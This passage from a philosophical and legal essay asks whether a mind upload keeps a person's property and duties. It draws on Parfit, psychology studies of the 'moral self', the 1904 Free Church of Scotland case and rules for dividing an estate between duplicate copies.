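Parfit could reply that the older man has broken no promise and owes none, and that the document passes the land on before he can enjoy it. That may be right, but it makes the outcome depend on whether the law lets a young man sign away an inheritance he only expects to receive. Had he already owned the estates and given them away, the gift would stand because the land was his at the time, whatever he believed twenty years later. The loss of his ideals doesn't affect the outcome in either case.

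The wife has aged too. Beck supposes that about twenty years have passed, and Parfit himself says that connections weaken considerably over such a period. If she too is a later self, her promise and her marriage vows no longer bind her, so she may no longer be the wife whose consent the document requires. Even if she hasn't changed, on this view the young man she married is as good as dead, and she is his widow. Beck argues that long-term commitments become very hard to make if every large change in a person creates a new self whom earlier promises don't bind.

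Parfit says that his view of identity makes it more plausible that she is bound than it would be if identity were a further, all-or-nothing fact, but he denies that the view entails this. He even allows that later selves might inherit commitments, as some people think children inherit their parents'. So someone can accept everything he says about psychological connections and still think the husband may take back the land.

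Mara's charity would be unwise to rely on the Russian's argument. Suppose the upload wakes without her generosity and wants to cancel her promise. If that loss makes it a new self, it cannot cancel the promise, but it also has no duty to pay. The charity would do better to argue that whoever now holds the money owes the debt.

### What people say when a character changes

The Russian's plea is still easy to understand, and many people would sympathise with his wife. Psychologists have tried to find out how common her reaction is. For *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) ran five online studies in the United States, asking people about different kinds of change to a person's mind.

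In the first study, 148 people read about Jim, an accountant who has damaged parts of his brain replaced after a car crash. Depending on the version, Jim then thinks and acts as before, or has lost his desires, his memories, his moral conscience or his ability to recognise objects. The readers rated the statement that the patient is still Jim from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement). The average rating was 2.3 when nothing mental had changed, 2.7 when he couldn't recognise objects, and 4.8, the highest, when he had lost his conscience.

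Three of the other studies used larger sets of traits. Participants in one considered pills that each remove a single trait, those in another considered a soul that moves into a new body, and those in the third considered an old friend they hadn't seen for 40 years.

| What people imagined | Participants | Scale | Moral traits | Memories | Desires and preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery after a crash | 148 | 1 to 7, disagreement that he is still Jim | 4.8 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
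| A pill that removes one trait | 209 | 0 to 100% changed | 60.7 | 39.2 | 40.4 |
| A soul in a new body | 318 | 1 to 7, agreement that the trait comes too | 4.7 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| A friend 40 years older | 79 | 0 to 100% effect on his true self | 62.3 | 36.1 | 31.1 |

In the remaining study, 118 people chose which of two traits was more likely to survive reincarnation. They chose honesty in 89% of its pairings and creativity in 47%. They chose every moral trait more often than any trait that had little to do with morality, including intelligence. This pattern held whether or not they believed in souls or reincarnation.

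The results don't simply reflect how much of the mind a change affects, or how distinctive the lost trait was. Losing the memory of one's commutes counted for less than becoming nearsighted or being cured of nearsightedness. Losing the ability to recognise loved ones scored 69%, against 19% for celebrities, although both are failures of the same faculty. Strohminger and Nichols suggest that people keep track of individuals largely to know whom they can trust and cooperate with, and that moral traits are the best guide to that.

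These findings give a test of values less support than they may seem to. Values cover much more than morality, and the studies classed many of them as desires and preferences, which counted for little. Losing the wish to be a doctor changed a person by 36% on average, and coming to hate gardening changed the old friend's true self by less than 19%. People gave special weight to moral character, which is only part of what Mara cares about. Heiphetz, Strohminger and colleagues (2018) report that, among moral beliefs, widely shared ones seem especially central to identity. An upload that kept Mara's honesty but lost her devotion to a particular charity might strike most people as the same woman, even though one of her values was gone.

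The averages are also moderate. The neutral midpoint of the scale for Jim was 4, so even people who read that he had lost his conscience leaned only slightly, on average, towards denying that he was still Jim.

#### Families of people with dementia

People may react differently to imagined surgery than to real changes in someone they know, so Strohminger and Nichols (2015) surveyed 248 relatives and friends of patients with one of three diseases. About three-quarters were the patient's spouse or partner. Frontotemporal dementia often damages moral behaviour, causing dishonesty or loss of empathy. Alzheimer's disease is best known for impairing memory. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) mainly destroys control of movement and served as a comparison.

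They rated how much the patient had changed on a list of traits and answered four questions about identity, including whether the patient seemed to be "still the same person underneath". On that question, where 5 meant completely, the average was 4.2 for ALS, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia. The diseases did not differ reliably in how much they interfered with daily life, so general disability doesn't explain the differences.

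A statistical model then estimated how strongly each kind of change predicted perceived identity loss, holding the others fixed. Moral change had a standardised coefficient of 0.73, meaning that an increase of one standard deviation in moral change was associated with an increase of 0.73 standard deviations in perceived identity loss. The coefficient for language problems was 0.15. Memory loss had no detectable effect, with a coefficient of −0.03.

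This is better evidence than the story about Jim, because the respondents had lived with the change. But the same person gave both the trait ratings and the identity ratings, and a wife who feels that her husband has become a stranger may judge him less kind for that reason. The finding on memory is also less certain than it looks. Among the 114 Alzheimer's patients alone, the coefficient for memory loss was 0.28. This was not statistically significant, but the group was too small to rule out an effect.

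### Whether these answers are about identity

The psychologists Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom have objected that answers like these may reflect judgments of similarity, not numerical identity. On this view, the answers resemble the everyday remark that someone is "a different person now", which only means that the person has changed.

The wording of the questions gives this objection some force. Two of those that Strohminger and Nichols put to families were whether the respondent still felt that they knew who the patient was and whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger. A wife can say that her husband seems like a stranger all the time and be quite certain that he is her husband. The earlier study of pills used a percentage scale that ran from "the same person as before" to "completely different now", and numerical identity doesn't come in percentages. (Strohminger and Nichols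 point out that ordinary people do seem to believe in partial survival, and that Parfit and Hume thought of identity as graded too. That shows that people's idea of identity is loose, which is some way from showing that it is the idea a court needs.)

Kevin Tobia tried to ask the question more precisely. His participants read a version of the story of Phineas Gage, the railway worker whose character reportedly changed after an iron rod went through his head in 1848. They then read two people's opinions of the man after the accident. Art thinks he differs in some respects but is still the same person, and Bart thinks he is not the same person. Participants marked on a seven-point scale whether they agreed with Art or Bart. Because Art already accepts that Phineas has changed, someone who thinks Phineas is very different but still the same person has no reason to side with Bart.

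Tobia also varied the direction of the change. In one version, reproduced in Knobe's *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts*, Phineas starts out extremely kind and enjoys helping people, then changes for the worse. In the other, he improves. Phineas changes by the same amount in both versions, but people were more inclined to see a break in identity when he got worse. Tobia reports in *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics* that the direction of change also affects ethical judgements about such cases.

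This asymmetry is hard to explain on either view. If people were only measuring similarity, the direction of the change shouldn't matter. It shouldn't matter if they were tracking numerical identity either, because becoming cruel doesn't end a man's existence any more than becoming kind does. Something else must be influencing them, and whether they approve of the change is an obvious candidate. People may think that everyone is good deep down, and so see improvement as revealing the real Phineas and decline as hiding him.

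Knobe treats personal identity as a dual character concept, one that people apply by two standards at once. Someone might say that a woman who runs experiments all day but ignores the evidence is a scientist in one sense but not in another. Phineas may likewise be the same man by the ordinary standard but not by one based on what he stood for. If this is right, Starmans and Bloom have found an ambiguity in the question, and some of the answers are about more than likeness. But the bank and the charity still need the ordinary standard.

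In *Me, My (Moral) Self, and I*, Everett, Skorburg and Livingston review the research on what they call the "moral self effect" and defend it against several criticisms, but they accept that how to measure identity and how far the effect extends are real issues. Strohminger and Nichols had wondered whether memory might matter more when people think about themselves. Molouki and Bartels (2017) studied which changes people believe their own selves could survive, and Stanley, Henne and De Brigard (2019) cite that work as evidence that people treat moral traits as defining their own selves too.

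*Investigating the Moral Self* describes a study by Prinz and Nichols (2016) in which participants judged that moral change, for better or worse, disrupted identity more than memory loss did. It also reports that people who score higher on a measure of psychopathy give moral traits less special weight, or none. Judgements about identity therefore depend partly on what the person judging cares about.

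Taylor, Kalbach and Rose described Stanley, a hacker of bad character who is injured in an accident, and varied separately whether he kept his moral character and his purpose in life. Across three studies, they report, purpose directly affected whether people thought he was the same person, and moral character did not. They presented this work as a poster, so it deserves less weight than the published papers. Still, purpose is closer than moral character to what a test of values is meant to capture. It also fits the case of the Russian, whose wife mourned the loss of his cause more than any change in his manners.

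Tobia's asymmetry should also make readers wary of their sympathy with the Russian's wife. In *Gauging Personal Identity*, on an LSE blog, Tobia suggests that the Russian's story may be persuasive partly because it describes a change for the worse, and he wrote a reversed version in which the young man starts with anti-socialist ideals. Suppose this man ties up his estates to keep them from the peasants, and makes his wife promise to hold him to it. In middle age he becomes generous and asks her to let him give them the land. Few people would admire her for refusing out of loyalty to his younger self, yet he has lost the ideals he called essential as completely as the first Russian did.

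### The like-minded stranger and the convert

Even if values are central to who someone is, having Mara's values may not be enough to be her successor. Suppose a man in another country who has never heard of Mara happens to value everything she valued, in the same order and for the same reasons. If likeness were enough, he could claim her estate when she died, and so could anyone else who matched her. Nobody would accept this. Requiring that a successor's values descend from Mara's rules it out, because the man's values would have been the same if she had never lived.

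A pupil is harder to exclude. Suppose Mara raises an orphaned niece who absorbs her values one by one, over many conversations, until she shares them all. The niece's values descend from Mara's through a chain of small causal steps, and nobody interfered. If Mara had cared about something else, the niece would have too. By the definition, the niece has continuity of values with Mara. But she is obviously not Mara, and she had a life of her own before she adopted any of Mara's views.

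So continuity of values isn't sufficient, even with descent included. A defender might add that the values must come with most of the original's memories and intentions. That would exclude the niece and include the upload, but the test would then closely resemble Parfit's Relation R, with values as one strand among several. Or the defender might accept that the niece continues Mara in one respect. If Mara wanted her work to go on, the niece may be the best person to run it. People have long chosen trustees for this reason, and a trustee must care about the founder's purposes but doesn't have to be the same person.

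The other half of the test, that a person continues only if their values do, also fails for living people. Suppose that at fifty Mara undergoes a religious conversion. She loses interest in her career, comes to regard her former generosity as vanity, and spends her days in prayer. Her old friends say that they don't recognise her. But she still owns her house and owes her creditors 90,000. It would be wrong for the bank to take the house because her values had changed since she took out the loan.

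It may be unfair to count this against the test, because the definition allows for change. If Mara prayed and argued her way from one outlook to the other, her new values descend from her old ones in an unbroken chain. A stronger counterexample is a small stroke that converts her overnight, leaving her lucid and able to manage her affairs, but with values that don't derive from her old ones. She still owns the house, just as the woman in Shoemaker's example still owns her car after a brain injury, so continuity of values isn't what makes her the owner.

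In *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, Adams (1989) explains why people would not want their rights and duties to shrink as they change. Because he treats his whole life as a single project, he can marry, take on a thirty-year mortgage or start a piece of scholarship that will take twenty years. He can also hope to grow in ways he can't foresee, even though he will surely lose some of his psychological connections to his present self. None of this would make much sense if his rights and duties shrank along the way. Adams accepts that a sufficiently radical break might fall outside the project, but he means something beyond the range of normal human life.

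He also draws on the philosopher Susan Wolf's argument about children. A small child has only weak connections to the adult she will become, yet parents who love her discipline her for that adult's sake. Similarly, if Mara leaves 50,000 in trust for a girl of four, the woman who collects it at twenty-five will share hardly any of the girl's values, but nobody would think the trustees had paid the wrong person.

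Adams mentions Kierkegaard, who set a much stricter standard. For Kierkegaard, being the same self in the morally important sense requires a person to take responsibility for her past and to keep reaffirming the same ethical or religious commitment. The young Russian might have endorsed this serious ideal, but plenty of people may fail to achieve it, and those who fail still have to repay their debts.

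These cases show that a living woman doesn't need continuity of values to keep what is hers, but they don't show that a copy can do without it. Mara never has to prove after her stroke that she is Mara, because she is the woman who was living in the house the day before. The upload has no such history. With all of Mara's memories and none of her values, it would know where everything was but wouldn't care what she wanted done with it. The charity could fairly object to putting it in charge of her affairs, even if some theories of identity would still count it as Mara.

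So if a test of values has a place, it is at the moment of takeover. A court that had accepted the upload as Mara could not reasonably withdraw its recognition later because the upload had become religious. Otherwise the upload would have a weaker claim to its house than any human owner has.

### Change from outside and change by reflection

The definition excludes values that someone else replaced. This exclusion matters because measuring drift by counting changed values doesn't show who changed them. Mara could end up with the same 49 commitments whether she reasoned her way through fourteen revisions or a technician made them while she slept. Most people would say that she had changed her own mind only in the first case.

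Mara's acceptance of the result would be a poor safeguard, because a technician who can install new values can also install satisfaction with them. The altered Mara would then sincerely report that she had never felt more herself. Her acceptance could still affect whether other people see her as the same person. In the Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium* on Tobia's paper, Jennifer Rowe plausibly suggests that people might be readier to see the new Gage as the old one if he consciously embraced the changes in his character.

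A better test is whether Mara's earlier values helped bring about the later ones. She moves her money from the hospital to the hospice because of what she already cared about and what she has learned about dying. Had the evidence been different, she could have left the money with the hospital. The technician's edits would have changed her values regardless of what she thought of the reasons for them. On this account, outside influence is not a problem in itself. A friend who persuades Mara with a good argument has in one sense changed her from outside, but the argument worked only because she could weigh it.

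Many changes in values fit neither description. Grief, illness and comfort can all alter what people care about without giving them a reason or involving anyone who intends the change. The Russian's ideals seem to fade in this way, since nobody attacks them and there is no sign that he thinks them through and finds them mistaken. He also rejects the change in advance, but that cannot always be enough to discredit a change. If it were, the anti-socialist landowner could discredit his own later generosity, and any twenty-year-old could veto what he might learn by fifty.

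The verdict may also depend on who is judging. Tobia's results suggest that people are more likely to see someone as the same person after an improvement than after a decline. If so, they may also describe a change they like as growth and one they dislike as tampering. A judge who shares the upload's new opinions is likely to conclude that the upload reached them through reflection. Asking how the change came about gives some protection against this bias, provided the judge asks before learning what the new values are.

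A person whose values are changed without her consent keeps her property. If kidnappers change Mara's values so that she adores them, she still owns her house, and she needs her rights more than ever. But the kidnappers should lose any right to benefit from what they did. If she signs over 900,000 to them the next morning, a court should set the gift aside, even though she signed it herself and meant it. The court should treat her donation to the hospice as binding, although that too would have surprised her at thirty.

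The upload whose values the technician replaced has done nothing wrong, and if it can suffer, it has standing like anyone else. But unlike the kidnapped Mara, it never held the estate before the tampering, so it has no earlier title to protect. It asks the court to let it carry out Mara's purposes, but the technician chose the purposes it has in mind, and it would ask just as sincerely if he had chosen others.

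## Whether a successor must share the original's beliefs

An upload could keep all of Mara's values and still come to disagree with her about what is true. Under the shared-belief test, a successor continues the original only if it holds the original's defining beliefs, so the upload could lose its claim over such a disagreement.

How strict the test is depends on which beliefs it covers and when the successor must hold them. Suppose Mara was a practising Catholic. She also believed her father was innocent of the theft he went to prison for, and that belief led her to pay lawyers to defend people she thought wrongly convicted. A scan destroys her, and the upload wakes with both beliefs. Within a year it has left the Church. It has also read old police files that Mara never saw, which prove her father was guilty.

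| Form of the test | What the upload must believe | After it leaves the Church | After it learns of her father's guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | All of Mara's defining beliefs, for as long as it claims her place | Fails | Fails |
| Weak | All of Mara's defining beliefs when it wakes, with freedom to change later | Passes | Passes |
| Limited to value | Mara's beliefs about what is good or right | Depends on what it still thinks about how to live | Passes |

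The police files make no difference under the value-limited form, because the upload can stop believing in her father's innocence and still believe that innocent people deserve a defence. Leaving the Church is less clear-cut, since a creed mixes claims about what happened with claims about how to live. An upload that stops believing in the resurrection but still thinks it should feed the hungry has kept more of Mara's beliefs about value than one that now regards charity as foolish.

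Requiring a successor to share the original's beliefs about value is close to requiring continuity of values, but the two tests can give different results. Mara might have sincerely believed that money was unimportant and still checked her balance every morning, in which case her beliefs about value were a poor guide to her values. And if the upload has to hold her moral beliefs permanently, it fails the first test as soon as it reasons its way to a new one, whereas continuity of values allows for that.

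Nearly every accurate copy would pass the weak form of the test on waking, because a scan good enough to reproduce Mara's memories and values would normally reproduce her beliefs too. The test would mainly catch scans that had gone wrong or that someone had tampered with. The strict form has much larger consequences, and judges have applied a very similar test to churches.

### The Free Church of Scotland

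In 1843 about a third of the Church of Scotland's ministers walked out in a dispute over landowners' power to nominate parish ministers, and founded the Free Church of Scotland. Getzler (2013), in *Faith, Trust, and Charity*, describes how they raised new endowments and built a parallel system of churches. They still held the establishment principle, which was that the state ought to support a true national church. Cranmer, in *Christian Doctrine and Judicial Review*, quotes their first Moderator, Thomas Chalmers, telling them that they were quitting a corrupted establishment but "would rejoice in returning to a pure one". The Free Church sent copies of his address to possible donors.

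Later in the century, most of the Free Church wanted to unite with the United Presbyterian Church, which opposed any state support for religion. The United Presbyterians also took a looser view of the Westminster Confession, the Calvinist creed of 1646 that both churches had inherited. The Confession teaches predestination, the doctrine that God decided from eternity who will be saved and who will not. To make union easier, the Free Church formally declared in the early 1890s that it did not teach that God condemns people irrespective of their own sin.

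The Free Church's General Assembly voted 643 to 27 in 1900 to unite with the United Presbyterians as the United Free Church, according to The Spectator's *The Decision Against the United Free Church of Scotland* (1904). The minority, mainly Highland ministers and their followers, tried to go on meeting as the Free Church but was locked out of the Assembly Hall. That December they sued for everything the Free Church had owned, arguing that donors had given the money to a church with particular doctrines and that the United Free Church no longer held them.

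The minority lost twice in the Scottish courts and appealed to the House of Lords, which ruled in their favour by five to two on 1 August 1904. The official report of *General Assembly of Free Church of Scotland v Lord Overtoun* (1904) lists "Identity" among its headings, next to "Trust" and "Church".

#### Lord Halsbury's reasoning

Lord Halsbury, the Lord Chancellor, treated the case as one about trusts, in which some people hold property for the benefit of others or for a purpose. He said that a court had only to find the trust's original purpose, without judging whether a doctrine was sound. He relied on *Craigdallie v Aikman*, a Scottish appeal of 1813. Under the rule in that case, if a congregation splits over its creed and its founding documents do not provide for this, the property stays with those who keep to the original creed, even if they are the minority.

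His argument went roughly like this:

1. Donors gave money to the Free Church to promote what it stood for.
2. The identity of a church "must consist in the unity of its doctrines", in words that the Free Presbyterian Church of Scotland, an earlier breakaway from the Free Church, later quoted with approval.
3. The Free Church's doctrines included the establishment principle and predestination.
4. The United Free Church had no united doctrine on these points, because the two churches that formed it had kept their separate views and agreed to say nothing about the differences.
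5. So the United Free Church was not the church the donors had given to, and it had no right to the money.

Halsbury accepted that anyone may change his religious beliefs according to his conscience. But when people leave money for a particular purpose, he said, their successors "have no right to change the object endowed". On this reasoning, the majority had done nothing wrong in changing their minds, but they had lost their right to the money.

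Lord Robertson, another judge in the majority, said that the United Free Church was a new body with a new name and had to prove that it was the same as the original beneficiaries. The minority, he said in a speech quoted in The Churchman's *The Month*, had simply stayed where they were. He did not think the size of each side made any legal difference. This principle matters because, if a majority could redirect a trust whenever it changed its mind, donors could not rely on their money going where they had sent it, and members who kept to the original terms could lose their church to those who had not.

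#### The two dissents

Lord Macnaghten asked whether the Free Church had been incapable of growth from birth, "a dead branch and not a living Church". He thought it had inherited the Church of Scotland's authority over its own doctrine, and he mocked the idea that Chalmers's address was a kind of prospectus, as if donors had been buying shares in a company. Lord Lindley pointed out that the model trust deed the Free Church adopted in 1851 expressly allowed union with other bodies of Christians.

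But the dissenters also thought there were limits to how far the church could change. Lindley said it had to remain Christian, Protestant and, in his own view, Presbyterian. The Churchman therefore saw no vital difference of legal principle between the two sides, which disagreed mainly about whether the establishment principle was fundamental. Even the majority did not agree about which beliefs were defining, since at least three of the five declined to give a final ruling on predestination. The Churchman remarked that most people would think predestination far more important than the establishment principle, yet the latter decided the case. The Free Church's own Assembly had declared in 1875 that the existing tie between church and state ought to end.

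#### Parliament divides the property

The decision gave all the Free Church's property to about thirty congregations. The Spectator reported that the funds came to well over a million pounds, and Getzler notes that the minority could not possibly have used it all. The historian F. W. Maitland said the law's dead hand had fallen on the living church "with a resounding slap".

Hansard (1904) records that two days after the judgment the prime minister, Arthur Balfour, would not say whether the government meant to legislate. The Spectator thought the decision was good law but that it fined a church "for presuming to think". It still advised against overturning the ruling, since taking property from its legal owner on grounds of policy would set a dangerous precedent. The shared-belief test had given the property to one church, but the result was unworkable. In 1905 Parliament passed the Churches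 (Scotland) Act, which set up a commission to divide the property equitably between the two churches.

### Later cases in Scotland and America

The Free Church split again in January 2000, when 22 ministers it had suspended withdrew and formed the Free Church of Scotland (Continuing). The new body claimed all the Free Church's assets. It argued that members had a fundamental right to go on protesting against the church's decisions, and that the majority had abandoned this principle in 1995.

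Lady Paton, who decided the case in 2005, thought she should examine doctrine only as far as needed to identify each side's essential principles. According to Gau's *Recent Ecclesiastical Cases*, she found that the right of continued protest was not a fundamental principle and that the majority had satisfied it anyway, so the majority could keep the property. But she also found that the breakaway group had not departed from any fundamental tenet. Both sides had passed the test, so shared belief could not decide between them. She declined to divide the property, partly because some breakaway ministers seemed to have defied the church's discipline.

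In another case in 2009, about a church and manse on Skye, Lord Uist relied on institutional continuity. Evangelical Times' *Free Church court victory* (2009) reports that he said the Free Church was the same body that had existed before the split and the breakaway church was a new one. Getzler writes that when the dispute returned to the Court of Session in 2011, the judges treated it as a matter of internal discipline rather than fundamental belief.

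American courts moved away from judging doctrine much earlier. *Watson v. Jones* (1872) concerned a Presbyterian congregation in Kentucky that had split over slavery. One side argued that the national church had lost its rights in the local property by departing from its doctrines. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to end the trust on that ground and deferred to the church's highest body.

Georgia law used to let a jury decide whether a denomination had abandoned its original doctrines. When two congregations in Savannah broke away from the national Presbyterian church, a jury found in their favour in the dispute over church property. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the verdict in *Presbyterian Church v. Hull Church* (1969). It held that the First Amendment, which protects religious freedom and bars an official religion, prevents civil courts from deciding who owns property by weighing the meaning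 and importance of religious doctrines. Justice Harlan agreed, but thought courts could still enforce a condition that a donor had stated expressly and clearly, such as a ban on ordaining women.

In *Jones v. Wolf* (1979), also from Georgia, the Court held five to four that a state court may apply neutral principles of law instead of deference. The court can read deeds, charters and church constitutions as it would any other legal documents, without asking which side is more faithful. A denomination that wants to keep its local churches' property can say so in the deeds beforehand.

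Belief can still matter outside the United States. In *The Judicial Resolution of Church Property Disputes*, Esau explains that Canadian courts still ask what a trust's terms are and which faction falls within them, but he concludes that the Canadian and American approaches differ less than they seem to.

Deference would be hard to apply to Mara's upload, because a person has no governing body like a church's General Assembly. Only Mara could say with authority which of her beliefs mattered. Neutral principles fit better, because a judge could read her contracts, her will and whatever else she signed before the scan without asking whether the upload still goes to Mass.

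### From churches to persons

The rule in the Free Church case protects people who gave money for a purpose. The church's trustees were never free to spend that money as they liked. Mara owned her 900,000 outright and could have spent it on anything. No earlier donor had given it to her on condition that it went to Catholic causes, so a successor that leaves the Church does not go against any donor's wishes.

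The rule does apply to property that Mara held for others. If she was trustee of a school fund whose deed required Catholic trustees, the upload would have to resign when it left the Church, just as Mara would have had to if she had lived and lost her faith.

Mara could also place her own money under such a rule, and might find it hard to escape. Esau describes a nineteenth-century Ontario case about land given for the Free Church of Scotland. Most of the congregation wanted to join another Presbyterian church, and the man who had donated the land agreed with them. The judge suggested that the majority could not keep the property against even one member who stayed faithful to the original terms. If Mara had given her money to a Catholic trust, neither her own conversion nor her upload's would have brought it back.

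Halsbury's claim about identity is also more plausible for churches than for people. Members of a church die and others take their places, so shared doctrine is a natural candidate for what makes it the same church a century later. The unbroken institution, which Lord Uist relied on in 2009, is another candidate. A person has many more possible links to her past, such as her body, memories, projects and friendships, and most of these can survive a change in her beliefs.

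Churches and people also differ in whether they are presumed free to change their beliefs. As The Spectator understood the decision, a church could alter its creed and keep its property only if its deed clearly reserved the power to do so. The paper advised the losing side to write such a clause into its constitution. Nobody expects a person to reserve this power in advance, and Mara did not need a document to let her stop being a Catholic.

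### The asymmetry argument

The difference between Mara and her successor suggests an argument against the strict form of the test:

1. Mara could have changed any of her beliefs and kept her estate.
2. If the upload continues Mara, it has the same rights in the estate that she had.
3. So if the upload continues Mara, it can change any of its beliefs and keep the estate.
4. Under the strict form, it loses the estate when it gives up a defining belief.
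5. So the strict form denies the upload a freedom that Mara had.

A defender of the test can reply that Mara owned her property because she had earned the money or bought the house, and losing her faith could not change that. The upload bought nothing, so its claim has to rest on some relation to Mara. If that relation includes shared belief, the upload stops continuing Mara when it leaves the Church, and it loses the rights that the second premise would give it.

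The upload does need some basis for its claim, but the reply doesn't show that this has to be shared belief. The upload could instead appeal to the fact that its mind came from Mara's, which would stay true however its opinions changed. If it appeals to continuity of values, it can stop believing in her religion and still qualify, provided its new outlook grew out of the old one.

The reply also assumes that whatever justified the claim at the start has to last. Many claims don't work like that. A man who buys a house needs the money on the day of the sale, but he doesn't lose the house if he is penniless a year later. If sharing Mara's beliefs matters, it could matter only when the upload takes over, which is the weak form of the requirement.

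Some living people hold property on condition that they keep their faith. Hutterites, a Christian group who live in farming colonies, own nothing individually and share the use of their colony's property. Esau reports that in *Hofer v. Hofer*, Canada's Supreme Court upheld the expulsion of several members of a Manitoba colony who had switched to the Radio Church of God, and rejected their claim to a share of the assets. A Manitoba court later ruled the same way against people whom another colony had expelled for insubordination, even though they had lived there all their lives.

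That is a severe result, but every member held their share under the same rule. Mara's case would be comparable only if she too would have forfeited her estate by leaving the Church, or if she had let the upload take over only on condition that it held Catholic beliefs. In the second case, the court would be enforcing her instructions, as Harlan thought it could, and would not need a general theory of what makes a successor hers.

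The asymmetry argument refutes the strict form as a general rule for persons, but it does not refute the weak form, because Mara had no moment of takeover when anyone could have examined her.

### Learning, pretence and judging creeds

The strict form penalises an upload for learning. It would ordinarily be good for the upload to read the police files, since they might make it more careful in choosing which prisoners to help. Under the strict form, the 900,000 at stake would give it a reason not to read them. A defender could exempt beliefs about ordinary facts and apply the test only to religion and politics, but this would not fully solve the problem, because religious and political beliefs often depend on facts too. If a historian's evidence persuades the upload that a miracle never happened, it loses part of its creed because it has learned something, or thinks it has.

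Even if Mara's beliefs were fairly stable, a requirement to keep all of them would soon become hard to meet. If she had 20 defining beliefs, each with an independent 2% chance of changing in any given year, the chance that all 20 survived would be 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, after one year and 0.98²⁰⁰, or less than 2%, after ten. Real beliefs tend to change together, which would make it more likely that all of them survived. But if Mara had lived and her beliefs had changed at the same rate, she would have been just as likely to fail the requirement herself.

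The test also gives an upload a reason to profess beliefs that it has lost. Professing a belief is easy, and there is good evidence that people do it when their position depends on it. Cranmer explains that by 1904, people in the Church of Scotland saw ministers' signing of the Westminster Confession as a kind of general assent. Halsbury upset this arrangement by insisting on the Confession's literal meaning. Christopher Johnston, the church's legal adviser, wrote that Halsbury's reading of predestination was "probably not now held by anybody south of the Grampians", the mountains that border the Highlands. In the 1905 Act, Parliament let the Church of Scotland choose its own wording for the declaration.

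Those ministers might say they signed in good faith, because everyone understood what the signature meant. The upload would have no such excuse if it told a court that it was still a believing Catholic. An upload that kept Mara's honesty, one of her most important values, would be more likely to admit its doubts, so it might do worse on the test than one that had lost that honesty.

A court that applied the test would also have to interpret creeds, even if it never said which were true. The Lords in 1904 said they were not concerned with whether predestination was sound. But Halsbury had to deal with the argument that the doctrine was a mystery beyond human understanding, and he rejected that argument because he thought the Confession's wording left no room for doubt. Counsel's arguments about theology and church history took up about 100 pages of the official report.

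Rivals have good reason to look for new departures from the original beliefs. After the Free Church of Scotland lifted its century-old ban on hymns, a report to the breakaway church's assembly argued that the change disqualified the Free Church from suing for property, because it no longer held to its historic principles (*Battle over Free Church of Scotland property may turn over hymn singing*, The Aquila Report).

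Mara's case would be harder in one respect, since she left no confession of faith. A judge would have to work out her defining beliefs from her letters and from people who knew her. Her heirs would be obvious witnesses, but they would inherit if the upload's claim failed, so they might greatly overstate how devout she was.

The weak form avoids some of these problems, because the upload can learn and change its mind freely once a court has recognised it. The judge would still have to decide what Mara believed at the time of the scan. Evidence of her beliefs is useful even if shared belief is not a condition of recognition, because a full set of unfamiliar political opinions in the upload would be a reason to examine what happened during the copying.

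A missing belief is also easier to repair than a missing value. If the scan lost Mara's knowledge that the hospice existed, someone could tell the upload about it, and an upload that still cared about the dying would probably want to help. Telling it would make no difference if the scan had lost her concern for dying people. This is a good reason to give values more weight than factual beliefs, though it applies less well to religious faith, which information can seldom restore.

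### Which moral beliefs people count

The value-limited form avoids many of these objections, and it fits some of what people say about identity. Heiphetz, Strohminger and colleagues asked children aged eight to ten how much a person would change if various moral beliefs changed. Some were beliefs that nearly everybody shares, such as that hitting people is wrong. Others were disputed, such as whether it is wrong to tell a lie to be kind. Like adults, the children thought a change in a widely shared belief would change the person more.

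In a second experiment, the researchers compared changes for the better with changes for the worse. Adults thought someone would change more by coming to accept hitting than by coming to reject it, but the children did not. The adults' answers seemed to depend partly on how much they expected each change to affect the person's friendships. The questions were about how much someone would change, so Starmans and Bloom's objection applies here too.

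The results are awkward for the strict test even if they do reflect judgements about identity. Churches and political parties divide over disputed beliefs, which people seem to think matter less to who someone is. The United Free Church lost its property over the establishment principle, but few people would think a neighbour had become someone else because she no longer wanted the state to support a church.

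A court could instead require only the moral beliefs that nearly everybody shares. This test would exclude an upload that thought cruelty was fine. But it would not help to show that an upload was Mara's successor, because most of her neighbours would also pass. The court would still need to know where the upload's beliefs came from.

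## Several successors with equal claims

When a scan destroys Mara and two flawless copies, A and B, wake in her place, both get their values from her in the same way. A test of continuity of values therefore gives the same result for each, as does a test of belief. But they can't both have everything they remember owning. Cushing's *You & Yours* (2020), a philosophical dialogue, presents the rival theories of identity through a court battle over an inheritance. A real court would have to decide what happens to the money even if it couldn't establish which theory was right.

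### Five ways to settle the estate

Mara's creditors take their 90,000 first, which leaves 810,000. A court could then follow any of five rules.

| Rule | A receives | B receives | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara chose A before the scan | 810,000 | Nothing | B wakes with no money |
| A lot | All or nothing | All or nothing | One copy loses everything by chance |
| Equal shares | 405,000 | 405,000 | More copies mean smaller shares |
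| Joint ownership | The whole, together with B | The whole, together with A | The copies may come to disagree |
| Nothing to either | Nothing | Nothing | The heirs gain if someone runs a second copy |

One reason to honor Mara's choice, if it was valid, is that the money was hers to give. B is also in an odd position to complain, since it remembers making the choice. But Mara chose without knowing which copy she would be, so to speak, and B may feel that she gambled with its livelihood.

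Drawing lots gives each copy an even chance of 810,000, or 405,000 on average. Equal shares give each copy 405,000 for certain, so there is little reason to draw lots for money. Drawing lots makes more sense for things that lose their value when divided. If Mara owned a violin worth 30,000, the copies could draw lots for it and the winner could pay the loser 15,000.

Ulrich, in *Would an Upload Be Me, or Just a Copy*, an opinion piece on the Carboncopies website, suggests that each copy might get an equal share of what the person owned at the moment of branching. He points out that the more copies there were, the less each would get. Nine copies of Mara would get 90,000 each.

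When the copying happened matters if the copies can copy themselves. Suppose A makes a copy of itself a year later, before anyone has spent anything. If the court divided the estate again by the number of living copies, each of the three would get 270,000. A and its copy would hold 540,000 between them, and B would have lost 135,000 because A copied itself. If the court instead divides only what the copied individual owned at the time of copying, A and its copy get 202,500 each, B keeps its 405,000, and A can't make money by copying itself.

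This doesn't settle what happens if someone later makes another copy from Mara's stored scan. That copy would have the same relation to Mara as A and B. If the court reopened the division for every new copy, A and B could never safely spend their shares. A closing date for claims would protect them but leave the later copy with nothing, so it would be fair to make whoever runs that copy provide for it.

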